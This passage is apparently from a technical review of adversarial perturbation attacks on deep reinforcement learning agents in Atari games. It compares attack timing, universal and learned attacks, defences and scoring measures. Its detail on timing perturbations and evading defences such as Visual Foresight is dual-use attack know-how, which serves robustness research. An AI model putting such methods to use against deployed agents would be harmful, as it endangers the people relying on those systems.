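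### Four schedules on Pong

Kos and Song compared schedules on their A3C agent, using FGSM at an epsilon of 0.001. The blind schedule, which perturbs every tenth frame, made about 125 injections per game, which implies roughly 1,250 decisions. The 120 in the table is also a count they reported. The remaining counts assume a game of the same length.

| Schedule | Decisions perturbed | Gradients computed | Effect on the score |
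|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 1,250 | 1,250 | Severe |
| Every tenth frame | 125 | 125 | Small |
| New perturbation every tenth frame, reused in between | 1,250 | 125 | As severe as every frame |
| Only when the value estimate exceeds 1.4 | 120 | 120 | Much larger than every tenth frame |

The second and third schedules need the same computation, but only the third does serious damage. Under the second, a single wrong move shifts the paddle slightly, and the nine clean decisions that follow are probably enough to correct it. The third reuses each perturbation, which works because consecutive frames look so alike that a perturbation computed for one still misleads the agent on the next few.

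The blind and value-guided schedules perturb almost the same number of frames, so the difference between them comes from timing. Kos and Song used the value estimate to disrupt the agent when it was close to scoring, but a high value doesn't always mean the next action matters. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will score whatever it does. The threshold of 1.4 depends on how the agent's training scaled and discounted rewards, so it would need adjusting for another agent.

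Kos and Song's agent saw one frame at a time. If an agent sees a stack of four frames and the attacker perturbs only the newest, each perturbed frame stays in the stack for four decisions. Perturbing every tenth frame then affects 40% of observations, and perturbing every fourth affects all of them.

### Attacking when the agent is confident

Lin and colleagues timed their attack by how strongly the agent preferred one action. They computed

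c(s) = highest action probability − lowest action probability

and attacked when c was at least β, a threshold that they varied to control the attack rate. If three actions have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, c is 0.87. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, c is only 0.15, and a threshold of 0.5 would leave that decision alone.

"Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents" tested DQN and A3C agents on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Chopper Command. At each chosen step, a Carlini–Wagner attack pushed the agent towards its least preferred action, with a target L-infinity size of 0.007, or 1.8 grey levels. On average, perturbing 25% of steps lowered the score as much as perturbing every step. The paper plotted score against attack rate and, for each agent, marked the lowest rate that matched the effect of perturbing every step. The 25% figure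 therefore comes from choosing β, the threshold for attacking a step, after seeing the results. An attacker who had to fix β in advance might need to perturb more steps.

For DQN agents, c also depends on the scale of the Q-values. Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 give a c of 0.42 after the softmax, while 20, 15 and 5 give 0.99. If an agent's Q-values are large, c can therefore exceed the threshold at nearly every step. Duplicate actions can lower c. If a Pong agent puts all its probability on moving up but splits it evenly between two actions that both do so, c is only 0.5.

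*Minimalistic Attacks* attacked a frame only when the entropy of the agent's action probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was low. On Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. Those six frames were about 1% of the 535 in a game. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply, with 27 frames attacked. Breakout gives the player five lives and takes one for each missed ball, so a few well-timed mistakes can end the game. Pong and Freeway don't end after a few mistakes, so attacking six frames would probably affect the score much less there.

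Attacked games also tend to be shorter, which makes percentages ambiguous. Suppose a clean game lasts 535 decisions, and six perturbations end it after 150. Those six perturbations cover 1.1% of the clean game but 4% of the attacked one.

An agent's confidence doesn't measure how much damage a mistake would do. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead describes an attack timed to do the most damage, and reports that attacking one or two steps is enough. Choosing those steps requires knowledge of the task. A second version of the attack trains another agent to decide at each step whether to attack and which wrong action to cause.

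### A 2026 comparison

Selective timing worked less well in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, which compared FGSM on every observation with two selective attacks, one based on Kos and Song's method and the other on that of Lin and colleagues. The table gives average scores over ten runs for undefended DQN agents whose weights the attacker knew.

| Game | No attack | FGSM on every observation | Kos and Song's timing | Lin and colleagues' timing |
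|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.8 | −20.3 | −18.4 | −17.9 |
| Breakout | 356 | 34 | 31 | 58 |
| Chopper Command | 3,556 | 401 | 770 | 1,181 |
| Seaquest | 2,385 | 17 | 89 | 150 |

The selective attacks still removed most of the score, but they usually left more of it than FGSM did. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding critical frames and setting thresholds. Its score tables don't include attack rates, so another reason could be that the selective attacks perturbed too few frames. When the attacker had to compute perturbations on a substitute agent, both selective attacks did more damage than FGSM on Breakout. The DQN agent scored 118 under FGSM, 88 with Kos and Song's timing and 68 with the timing from Lin and colleagues.

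Choosing when to attack also takes time. On Pong, a version of Lin and colleagues' attack needed 13.4 milliseconds per perturbation, compared with 5.3 for FGSM. If it perturbed a quarter of the decisions, its total computing time would be about 37% lower than that of FGSM perturbing all of them, rather than 75% lower.

Choosing when to attack doesn't help if the perturbation cannot change the agent's action. A Pong agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' defence scored 18.9 without an attack and between 16.1 and 17.4 under the three attacks.

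### One perturbation for the whole game

Kos and Song reused each perturbation for nine frames, but an attacker can reuse one for much longer. Pan and colleagues chose the 12 of the first 60 frames on which the agent's Q-values varied most between actions. They estimated the gradients for those frames by querying the agent, averaged them, computed one perturbation from the average and added it to every frame after the first 60. The next table gives the reward over the first 500 frames.

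| Game | Epsilon | No attack | New perturbation for each frame | One perturbation reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.005 | 6 | −13 | −9 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43 | 2 | 27 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43 | 2 | 11 |

The reused perturbation was weaker in both games, especially in Enduro at the smaller budget. Part of the gap arises because the attacker leaves the first 60 frames unperturbed and uses a less demanding method to estimate gradients.

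The attack's effect also depends on which frames are used to compute the perturbation. In a driving simulator, the agent scored 571 without an attack. With an epsilon of 0.05, a perturbation computed from the 12 frames with the most varied Q-values cut the score to 30, while one computed from the 12 with the least varied cut it to 303.

Tekgul and Marchal computed their universal perturbations in advance from one recorded episode, keeping only the states in which the agent's preference among actions was stronger than average. They went through those states repeatedly, and wherever the current perturbation failed to change the action, they added the smallest further change that would. They stopped once the perturbation changed the action in 95% of the states, or after a maximum number of passes. In their Pong and Freeway results, this method nearly matched FGSM at an epsilon of 0.01.

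For a DQN agent on Pong, this preparation took 36 seconds when each position in the stack had its own pattern and 138 seconds when all four shared one. Adding the finished perturbation to a frame took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds to compute a new one with FGSM. At 1,250 decisions per game, the attacker would have to play about 23 games to make up the preparation time with separate patterns, or 87 with a shared one. FGSM was already fast enough for live play, so the more important advantage is having the perturbation ready before the frame arrives.

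According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), such methods need tens to thousands of forward and backward passes in advance and none during play. The survey also describes CopyCAT, which prepares one perturbation for each action the attacker may want to cause. The attacker can then steer the agent by switching between the stored perturbations.

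Zhang and colleagues' defence, trained for an epsilon of 1/255, kept its full Pong score of 21 under every attack that Tekgul and Marchal tried at 0.01. At 0.02, FGSM lowered the score to −14.6 and the universal perturbation lowered it to −20.6. The FGSM score varied widely between games, so this is only weak evidence that the universal attack is stronger. On Freeway, the defended agent still scored above 29 at 0.02.

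Another defence, Visual Foresight, predicts the current frame from earlier ones and checks whether the agent would choose the same action on both the predicted and the actual frame. On Pong at 0.01, the defended agent achieved the full score of 21 under FGSM but only 0.4 under a universal perturbation, which is the same for every frame. This is probably because the earlier frames contain the same pattern, so the predicted frame does too. Testing only with perturbations computed separately for each frame would have missed this weakness.

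### Linking perturbations over time

A universal perturbation never changes, while FGSM can reverse every pixel's change from one decision to the next. The limit proposed in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* allows anything in between:

size of δ_t ≤ ε and size of (δ_t − δ_{t−1}) ≤ ε̄

Suppose ε is 2.55 grey levels and ε̄ is 0.5. A pixel then takes 6 decisions to go from no change to the full budget, and 11 to go from one extreme to the other. An attack therefore cannot inject a full-strength perturbation at one isolated decision, and a timed attack must start building it up several decisions before the critical moment.

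*TCRL* (2026), a training method for agents that must obey safety constraints, adjusts the limit on change based on the size of the previous perturbation. The limit grows over time, so the attacker can gradually strengthen the perturbations. A single value of ε̄ would not describe this attack.

Attackers can also link perturbations across frames without formally limiting how many frames they attack. Lin and colleagues planned a sequence of actions towards a chosen game state and perturbed each observation to make the agent follow the plan. With targets fewer than 40 steps away, this succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where random enemies made the future hard to predict.

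*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* introduces AAT, an attack that generates each perturbation with a network that uses the last 5, 10 and 20 steps. AAT lowered the undefended DQN agent's Breakout score to 6.6, compared with 34.3 for FGSM. On Pong, the agent with Zhang and colleagues' defence scored −8.2 under AAT and 17.4 under FGSM. AAT also learns which perturbations reduce future reward, so its use of past steps may explain only part of its improvement over FGSM. It takes only 1.56 milliseconds to generate a perturbation on Pong, but its training used 40,000 recorded games.

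It is unclear how much occasional perturbations can affect agents with a running memory. *CIVA* argues that the memory dilutes the perturbations, so attacks that treat each frame separately struggle to build up an effect. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that control simulated bodies, tests whether memory instead amplifies them. It perturbs every nth observation and looks for the lowest frequency that destabilises the agent. The same test would suit Atari agents with memory.

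### Two attacks side by side

In a hypothetical Pong game of 1,250 decisions, attack A uses FGSM at every decision. Attack B uses ten-step PGD with a larger epsilon, but only at the 120 decisions where the value estimate is highest.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Grey levels | 0.255 | 1.02 |
| Decisions perturbed | 1,250 (100%) | 120 (9.6%) |
| Gradients per perturbation | 1 | 10 |
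| Gradients per game | 1,250 | 1,200 |
| Sum of epsilons over the game | 1.25 | 0.48 |

Attack B's epsilon is four times as large, but Attack A perturbs ten times as many decisions, and its total is 2.6 times B's. The two attacks need almost the same amount of computation, although B also has to read the value estimate at every decision. We can't determine from these figures which attack would make the agent lose more points. If A recomputed its perturbation only every tenth decision, it would need 125 gradients instead of 1,250, with the same epsilon and the same number of perturbed decisions.

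## From changed actions to lost score

An attack lowers the score only by changing the agent's actions, but the FGSM results of Ali and colleagues showed that the share of changed actions is a poor predictor of how much the score drops.

### Harmless and decisive changes

If an agent always takes its top-ranked action, each observation has a threshold, which is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the agent's action. Raising the budget has no effect on that decision until the budget reaches the threshold. Beyond that, a larger budget helps the attacker only if it can make the agent take a worse action than a smaller budget could.

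For DQN agents these thresholds are often very low. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ran a 100-step targeted attack at an epsilon of 0.005 on a Pong DQN and on an image classifier with a similar architecture. The attack produced the target action every time, but the target label only 15% of the time. They attribute the difference partly to training. A classifier's loss rewards a wide gap between the correct label and the others, while DQN training only rewards accurate Q-values, which lie close together whenever one move is nearly as good as another.

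An attack can easily make the agent swap one action for another of nearly equal value, but this often lowers the score only slightly. If moving up is worth 2.00 and staying still is worth 1.99, swapping them loses about 0.01, provided the estimates are right. RADIAL, a defence by Oikarinen and colleagues, takes this into account. Its training penalty for a possible swap grows with the difference between the two Q-values, so the agent doesn't have to separate equally good actions. Other changes are harmless because two of Pong's actions move the paddle the same way, or because the ball is far enough away that the agent has time to correct.

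Several wrong moves can also lose a point together even when each would be harmless alone. Suppose each point in Pong depends on one return, and the agent misses the ball if at least six of its last ten moves are wrong. If each move is wrong independently with the same probability, the results are roughly as follows.

| Moves that are wrong | Balls missed | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 21 |
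| 40% | 17% | 17 |
| 60% | 63% | −9 |
| 80% | 97% | −20 |

Raising the share of wrong moves from 20% to 40% lowers the score by four points, and raising it from 40% to 60% lowers it by another 26. After that the score can drop only a little further, because it cannot fall below −21. Measured scores show the same shape, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, even though real attacks do not spread their errors independently.

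A perturbation can also overshoot. Kos and Song mapped their Pong agent's actions on a plane through one observation, with the FGSM direction along one axis and a random direction along the other. The map was split into many small regions, even after they merged the actions that have the same effect. Moving further in the FGSM direction can therefore take the observation through a region where the agent chooses a bad action and into one where it chooses a good action. An FGSM attack always uses its full budget, so it can miss a harmful perturbation that it would have produced with a smaller budget.

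### The normalised drop

Pong scores can be negative, while BankHeist scores run into the thousands. To put losses on one scale, divide them by the most the agent could have lost:

normalised drop = (clean return − attacked return) / (clean return − lowest possible return)

For a Pong agent that falls from 21 to −17.85, this gives

(21 + 17.85) / (21 + 21) = 38.85 / 42 = 92.5%

Dividing by the clean return alone would give 185%. In Freeway, BankHeist and RoadRunner the two measures agree.

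*CIVA* uses the simpler division, 18/21, to report a drop of 85.71% for a Pong agent whose score fell from 21 to 3. The normalised drop is 18/42, or 42.9%. The agent was still winning, though a reader could easily take the published figure to mean that the attack almost destroyed it. The attack also began only at step 200, and no attack can take back points the agent has already won.

The normalised drop is not very informative for weak agents. A Pong agent that falls from −19 to −21 has a normalised drop of 100% after losing only two points, so the clean return should be reported with the percentage. The drop is negative if an agent scores higher under attack than without one.

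### One sweep, several rankings

Oikarinen and colleagues attacked undefended DQN and A3C agents at three budgets, using ten-step PGD on every observation. The table gives average returns over 20 games. They left out A3C on Freeway because the agent never learned the game.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.85 |
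| Pong | A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.85 |
| BankHeist | DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| BankHeist | A3C | 1,109.0 | 1,102.5 | 534.5 | 115.0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The DQN agents are at or near the lowest score by one grey level, so their whole decline happens below the smallest budget tested. The A3C agents decline within the tested range, but at different budgets.

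| A3C agent | Normalised drop at 1/255 | At 3/255 | At 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0% | 0% | 92.5% |
| BankHeist | 0.6% | 51.8% | 89.6% |
| RoadRunner | 9.8% | 91.2% | 99.0% |

A tester who tries only one budget could reach opposite conclusions about these agents, depending on the budget chosen. On RoadRunner, the DQN agent scores about 9,000 points more than the A3C agent without an attack, but the A3C agent scores 31,000 points more at 1/255, and both have lost practically everything at 5/255. At 3/255, the Pong A3C agent scores 21 and looks immune, while the BankHeist A3C agent has lost half its score. Two grey levels higher, at 5/255, the Pong agent has the larger percentage drop, although the gap of three percentage points is only slightly more than its standard error.

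Some declines are more gradual. The same paper tested PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On training levels, an undefended agent playing Fruitbot scored 30.2 without an attack and 25.7, 15.6 and 8.8 at the three budgets, so it lost between three and five points per grey level throughout. Those scores are averages over 1,000 games on up to 200 different levels, and averaging many steep declines that occur at different budgets produces a smooth curve.

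Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the A3C agents held up better. Their A3C network has max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small block, so small changes to the other values have no effect unless one of them becomes the largest. A3C training also involves more randomness, which may teach the agent to recover from an occasional wrong move. Both reasons are conjectures, because the agents differ in both architecture and training. Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since Huang and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable even when every agent had the same architecture. The closely spaced Q-values that Sun, Zheng and colleagues point to could also contribute. PGD may also be a poor attack on these A3C agents.

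### When a larger budget raises the score

In several of the tests, agents scored higher under a larger attack budget. RADIAL's defended DQN scored 33.2 on Freeway without an attack, 33.35 at 1/255 and 33.4 at 3/255. Its defended PPO agent scored 7.12 on the ProcGen game CoinRun without an attack and 7.34 at 5/255. Oikarinen and colleagues explain that PGD only tries to change the agent's action, which can raise the score because the original course of play was not necessarily the best one.

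The explanation is sound, but these numbers hardly show it happening. Neither rise is much larger than its standard error.

A higher budget cannot make an agent safer against the best possible attack. Every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 3/255, so an attacker with the larger budget can use the same perturbations as one with the smaller. If the average return rises with the budget by more than noise can explain, the attack at the larger budget failed to find perturbations as damaging as those found at the smaller one. A tester can therefore report, for each epsilon, the lowest average return from any attack at that budget or below. The undefended Pong DQN in the first table would then score −21 at 5/255 instead of −20.85. Choosing the lowest of several noisy averages makes the result slightly too low, so the tester should rerun the chosen attack on fresh games.

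### Attacked return as an upper bound

The worst-case return at a budget is the lowest expected return that any attacker within that budget could cause. The return measured under a real attack within the budget is therefore at least that high, apart from sampling error. A score of 21 under PGD shows that this attack failed, but another attack within the same budget might still lower the score.

An attack can be weak because it misses a perturbation that would change the action, or because it causes the wrong change. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) separate these two weaknesses with the example of an agent that must cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wide one. The narrow bridge is better when the agent can see clearly, but the wide one is safer in fog.

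Suppose the agent earns 10 points for crossing the narrow bridge, 8 for crossing the wide one and 0 if it falls. Within the budget, the attacker can change the agent's choice at the fork and can make it step off the narrow bridge but not the wide one. The usual attack moves the agent away from its preferred action, so at the fork it sends the agent to the wide bridge, where it earns 8 points. A better attacker leaves the fork alone, waits until the agent is on the narrow bridge and makes it fall, so it earns 0. Both attackers use the same epsilon, and the second perturbs fewer observations.

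Calculating the exact worst case is infeasible for full games. Oikarinen and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. There are also too many possible games to check each one. If the attacker can cause any of m actions at each of n decisions, there are mⁿ action sequences. With three actions and 80 decisions, about five seconds of play, that is 3⁸⁰, or roughly 1.5 × 10³⁸.

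### Three measures built on proofs

Upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs give another view of the worst case. Each of the following measures uses them differently.

Zhang and colleagues reported the action certification rate, the share of actions proved safe, for their defended agents. A rate of 100% on a set of games means that no attack could have altered those games, if the agent and the game both behave deterministically. Below 100%, the rate is a poor guide to points. As Oikarinen and colleagues observe, one changed action early on can send the agent down an entirely different path, and the rate on the original path doesn't measure how safe the agent would be on the new one.

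Greedy worst-case reward plays the game out instead. At each decision, the program

1. computes a lower and an upper bound on every action's output under all perturbations within epsilon;
2. keeps each action whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound;
3. takes the kept action with the lowest clean Q-value, or the lowest clean probability for A3C;
4. adds the reward and moves on to the next state.

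Suppose three actions have Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. With bounds of 0.3 either side, the highest lower bound is 1.7. The second action can reach 1.8 but the third can reach only 0.8, so the program rules out the third and takes the second. With bounds of 0.8 either side, the highest lower bound falls to 1.2 and the third action can reach 1.3, so the program takes the third.

Absolute worst-case reward follows every kept action at every decision and reports the lowest total. Because the bounds never exclude an action that an attacker could cause, this total is a true lower bound in a deterministic game with a deterministic agent:

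absolute worst-case reward ≤ worst-case return ≤ return under any attack

It also runs into the mⁿ problem, while the greedy version needs only one pass through the game.

The greedy version is neither an upper nor a lower bound. At the fork in the bridge example, it takes the lower-valued action, the wide bridge, and gives a score of 8, although the worst case is 0. On RoadRunner, it gave RADIAL's defended DQN 45,770 points, more than the clean return of 44,495. That difference is within sampling error, but a true lower bound should exceed the clean average only by chance.

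Greedy worst-case reward can also be far too pessimistic. The undefended A3C agent on Pong scores 21 under PGD at 1/255, but −21 by the greedy measure, and its certification rate is zero. This is probably because the bounds are loose. The fast layer-by-layer range calculation that RADIAL uses in training lets every unit take its worst value independently of the others. Suppose two units both equal the same input x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but if x can vary between −0.1 and 0.1, the range calculation gives −0.2 to 0.2, because it lets one unit be high while the other is low. Over several layers, such errors can grow until every action seems possible. The greedy measure then scores the agent as if it took its lowest-rated action at every decision.

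For this agent, PGD and the greedy measure rule out no score from −21 to 21. The greedy measure also does not distinguish between the undefended agents, because it scores DQN and A3C within a point of the lowest score in every game tested. It is more useful for agents trained to have tight bounds. RADIAL's defended A3C had proofs for only 75.5% of its Pong actions but scored 21 by the greedy measure, which suggests that any changes to the other actions were harmless.

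Oikarinen and colleagues checked the greedy measure against the absolute one by testing whether their defended agent would score its first point in the opening 80 frames of Freeway. At budgets of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, presumably in grey levels, the two measures agreed in every episode. At 1.3 and 1.4 they agreed in 37 of 40, and the greedy measure was too optimistic in the other three. The certification rate matched the absolute measure less closely. This is a mild test because 99.8% of that agent's actions are certified at 1/255, so the paths could branch at only about 0.16 of the 80 decisions on average. The test shows little about undefended agents, whose paths could branch at nearly every decision.

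### Attacks that plan over the episode

An attacker who wants to steer the agent onto the narrow bridge has to learn how the game unfolds. One way is to train the attacker by reinforcement learning and reward it for the agent's losses. SA-RL, an earlier method of this kind, learns to output the perturbation itself. That works for robots with a dozen sensor readings, but on Atari the attacker would have to choose changes to 28,224 pixel values at every decision.

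PA-AD, the method of Sun, Zheng and colleagues, uses a trained network, the director, to choose how the agent's behaviour should change, and an ordinary gradient attack, the actor, to find a perturbation that produces the change. Against an agent that always takes its top-ranked action, the director picks one of at most 18 actions, and the actor tries to raise that action above the others. Against an agent that samples its actions, the director outputs one number per action, positive for those that should become more likely and negative for the rest, and the actor shifts the probabilities as far in those directions as the budget allows.

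Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with an exact actor, yields the strongest possible attack at a given epsilon. In practice, the director may not finish learning, and FGSM or PGD only approximates the exact actor. The return measured under the attack is therefore still an upper bound on the worst-case return, though often a much lower one than other attacks give.

The table compares PA-AD with attacks that treat each decision separately. All the attacks target undefended agents that take four-frame stacks as input, and an L-infinity limit applies to the perturbations. A2C is a close relative of A3C. The ten-step attack uses momentum. Every average covers 1,000 games.

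| Agent and game | Epsilon | No attack | FGSM | Ten steps | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −10 | −14 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 53 | 52 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 12 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −4 | −11 | −13 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 86 | 74 | 44 |
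| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 9,198 | 5,410 | 2,773 |

PA-AD left the lowest score in all 13 tests in the paper, including the eight here, but its advantage varies widely. It removed the remaining 15,800 points on DQN RoadRunner but did no better than ten steps with momentum on DQN Seaquest. The budgets are also so small that storing the attacked images in 8 bits would undo most of the attacks in the table. A budget of 0.0002 is a twentieth of a grey level.

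An undefended A2C agent scored 1,228 on BankHeist without an attack. At a budget of one grey level (1/255), the usual attack on the agent's top-ranked action reduced its score to 972 and PA-AD reduced it to 436. At 3/255 the scores were 697 and 284, so PA-AD did more damage at one grey level than the usual attack at three. The near-perfect scores of Oikarinen and colleagues' A3C agents at 1/255 therefore look less reassuring, although those were different agents with single-frame inputs.

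PA-AD can also reveal weaknesses in a defended agent. On RoadRunner, RADIAL's defended DQN scored 39,102 without an attack. With 30 PGD steps at an epsilon of 3/255, the usual attack reduced this to 9,808 and PA-AD reduced it to 1,366. Both attacks used the same epsilon and number of steps, so the difference comes from which action the attacker aimed for. On BankHeist at 1/255, even PA-AD did not lower the score of Zhang and colleagues' defended agent, nearly all of whose actions are provably safe.

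The drawback is that the director needs training, which took five million frames against each DQN agent, almost as many as the six million used to train the agent itself, and ten million against each A2C agent.

Later comparisons have not always favoured PA-AD. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* tested it on four undefended Breakout agents whose weights the attacker knew, and it was weaker than FGSM on all four.

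| Breakout agent | No attack | FGSM | PA-AD | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 356 | 34 | 46 | 6.6 |
| A3C | 385 | 35 | 54 | 8.2 |
| TRPO | 416 | 35 | 48 | 6.0 |
| PPO | 427 | 41 | 66 | 6.9 |

The paper argues that PA-AD is weaker because each of its perturbations is independent of the earlier ones. That doesn't fit the theory, under which a fully trained PA-AD with an exact actor should do at least as well as FGSM at the same budget. More likely, the director had not learned enough or the actor worked poorly under this paper's L2 limit. AAT, the paper's own learned attack, was the strongest against three of the four agents. TSGE, another learned attack, matched it against the DQN agent with a score of 6.4.

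*CIVA*, from August 2026, attacks DreamerV3, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment. It uses the agent's estimate of future reward instead of a trained director. Before the attack, it computes 600 perturbations that lower this estimate and extracts the 32 patterns that account for most of them. During play, it searches only combinations of those patterns, which is much faster than searching all 12,288 pixel values.

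In the Pong test, at a budget of 24/255, the agent averaged 3 points under CIVA, 17 under PA-AD and 7 under MAD, which tries to change the action probabilities as much as possible. Each average covers only five games. On a simulated walking robot, PA-AD changed the agent's action probabilities more than CIVA did but reduced its reward less, by 17% compared with 26%.

Learned attackers are also useful for training defences, but training an agent and an attacker in turn doubles the play required. Because the attacker's gain is the agent's loss, the attacker's estimate of future reward against a fixed agent is the agent's worst-case estimate with the sign reversed. Nakanishi and colleagues use this to derive an attacker from the agent's own estimates, so they can avoid training one separately. Their algorithms build on soft actor-critic, a method used mainly for continuous control, so they would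 need adapting for Atari.

### Random noise as a control

A fall in score under attack could mean that the attacker found a weakness, or only that the agent copes badly with any disturbance. Comparing the attack with random noise of the same size helps distinguish these explanations.

Kos and Song ran such a test on their A3C Pong agent, but the noise didn't match the attack. They drew each pixel's change uniformly between 0 and a maximum β. The table gives the typical L2 norm of this noise on their 42-by-42 frames.

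| Perturbation | Largest change | L2 length | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.001 | 0.04 | Severe |
| Noise, β = 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.48 | Small |
| Noise, β = 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.21 | Severe |

The mismatch strengthens the paper's main conclusion, since noise with more than eleven times the L2 norm of the FGSM perturbation did little harm. The severe result at 0.05 is harder to interpret, because the overall brightening of the picture may have caused the agent to fail. The noise only brightens pixels, by an average of 0.025, or 6.4 grey levels. A uniform brightening of that size accounts for three quarters of the noise's squared L2 norm, and random variation accounts for the rest.

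Sun, Zheng and colleagues used a better control, which randomly moves every pixel up or down by exactly epsilon. This noise is the same size as an FGSM perturbation under all three norms. At the budgets in their table, it made little or no difference in most games. The DQN agents kept their 21 points on Pong and 34 on Freeway, for example. But on Seaquest, the noise lowered the DQN agent's score from 10,650 to 8,177. FGSM lowered it to 3,820, so random changes of the same size were enough to cause about a third of that loss.

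Noise does more harm at larger budgets. At 3/255, it reduced the score of RADIAL's defended DQN on RoadRunner from 39,102 to 23,766. The same agent scored 39,866 under a 30-step attack targeting the action with the lowest Q-value. Without the noise control, a tester might have taken that score as a sign of robustness.

The noise control can also reveal when a learned attacker has failed to train. Under SA-RL, the DQN agents scored 20 on Pong and 43,615 on RoadRunner, compared with 21 and 44,725 under noise. SA-RL is a strong attack on small control tasks, so these scores show that its training failed on Atari. They don't show that the agents could resist an attacker who plans ahead.

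## Comparing published results and reporting a new one

Training an Atari agent can take days, so papers on new defences often copy older scores instead of repeating the tests. RS-DQN, a defence from Fischer and colleagues, is one whose scores have been copied. It trains two networks at once. One learns Q-values in the ordinary way. The other, the student, plays the game and learns to choose the same actions as the first, even when an attacker perturbs its input. Zhang and colleagues printed RS-DQN's scores beside those of their own defence, SA-DQN, and Oikarinen and colleagues then printed them beside those of SA-DQN and RADIAL.

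### The copied scores

On BankHeist, RS-DQN scores 191 under attack, SA-DQN 1,232 and RADIAL's DQN 1,350. All three teams used an L-infinity budget of about one grey level, but they got these scores in quite different ways, so the scores may be less comparable than they look.

| Setting | RS-DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL's DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 frames | 1 frame | 1 frame |
| Epsilon | 0.004 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
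| Attack steps | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Training frames | 4 million | 6 million | 10.5 million |
| Test games | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Clean BankHeist score of the team's undefended DQN | 222 | 1,308 | 1,326 |

Zhang and colleagues disclosed that the RS-DQN scores came from a weaker attack with only four steps. They also warned that their own clean scores might look low because other DQN papers typically train for 20 million frames. They state in their appendix that their agents do not stack frames. Oikarinen and colleagues explained in a caption that RS-DQN has no scores at larger budgets because its developers had released neither code nor models. The caption doesn't mention the four-step attack, and it describes the scores as averages over 20 runs, which is wrong for the RS-DQN row.

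The difference in steps probably matters least. Fischer and colleagues also tested the same agents with 50 steps, and all four scores were within two standard errors of the four-step results. If anything, the frame stack made RS-DQN's test harder, because the attacker could change four times as many values.

The scores that both later papers copied also come from agents that Fischer and colleagues trained while an attacker perturbed their observations, not from the set they trained normally. Neither table mentions this training attack. The attack strengthens the action the agent already prefers, so training seems to go well, but the agent may do badly once the perturbations stop.

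| Game | Copied scores, clean and attacked | Scores after normal training, clean and attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.73, 18.13 | 16.73, 15.87 |
| Freeway | 32.93, 32.53 | 29.33, 27.93 |
| BankHeist | 238.66, 190.67 | 112.66, 121.33 |
| RoadRunner | 12,107, 5,753 | 11,920, 9,293 |

The copied column mostly makes RS-DQN look better, with the higher clean score in every game and the higher attacked score in three. The exception is RoadRunner, where the normally trained agent scored 9,293 under attack, a loss of 22% from its clean score, compared with 52% in the copied figures. The two attacked scores are only about one standard error apart, so the training attack may not have caused the difference.

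### Where the BankHeist gap comes from

On BankHeist, the attack lowered RS-DQN's score from 238.66 to 190.67, a drop of 20%, and SA-DQN's from 1,235.4 to 1,232.4, a drop of 0.2%. SA-DQN's attacked score is 1,042 points higher than RS-DQN's, but its clean score was already 997 points higher, so about 96% of the gap existed before the attack.

Zhang and colleagues attributed their higher rewards to training the defended agent directly instead of having it imitate another network. That may help, but it can't explain why the two teams' undefended agents, which were trained without imitation, differ even more in reward. On BankHeist, Fischer and colleagues' undefended DQN scored 222, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 1,308. The learning rates differed by a factor of 30 on this game because Zhang and colleagues lowered theirs when training failed to converge reliably. On RoadRunner, Fischer and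 colleagues' undefended DQN scored 9,407, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 43,390 when Oikarinen and colleagues tested it.

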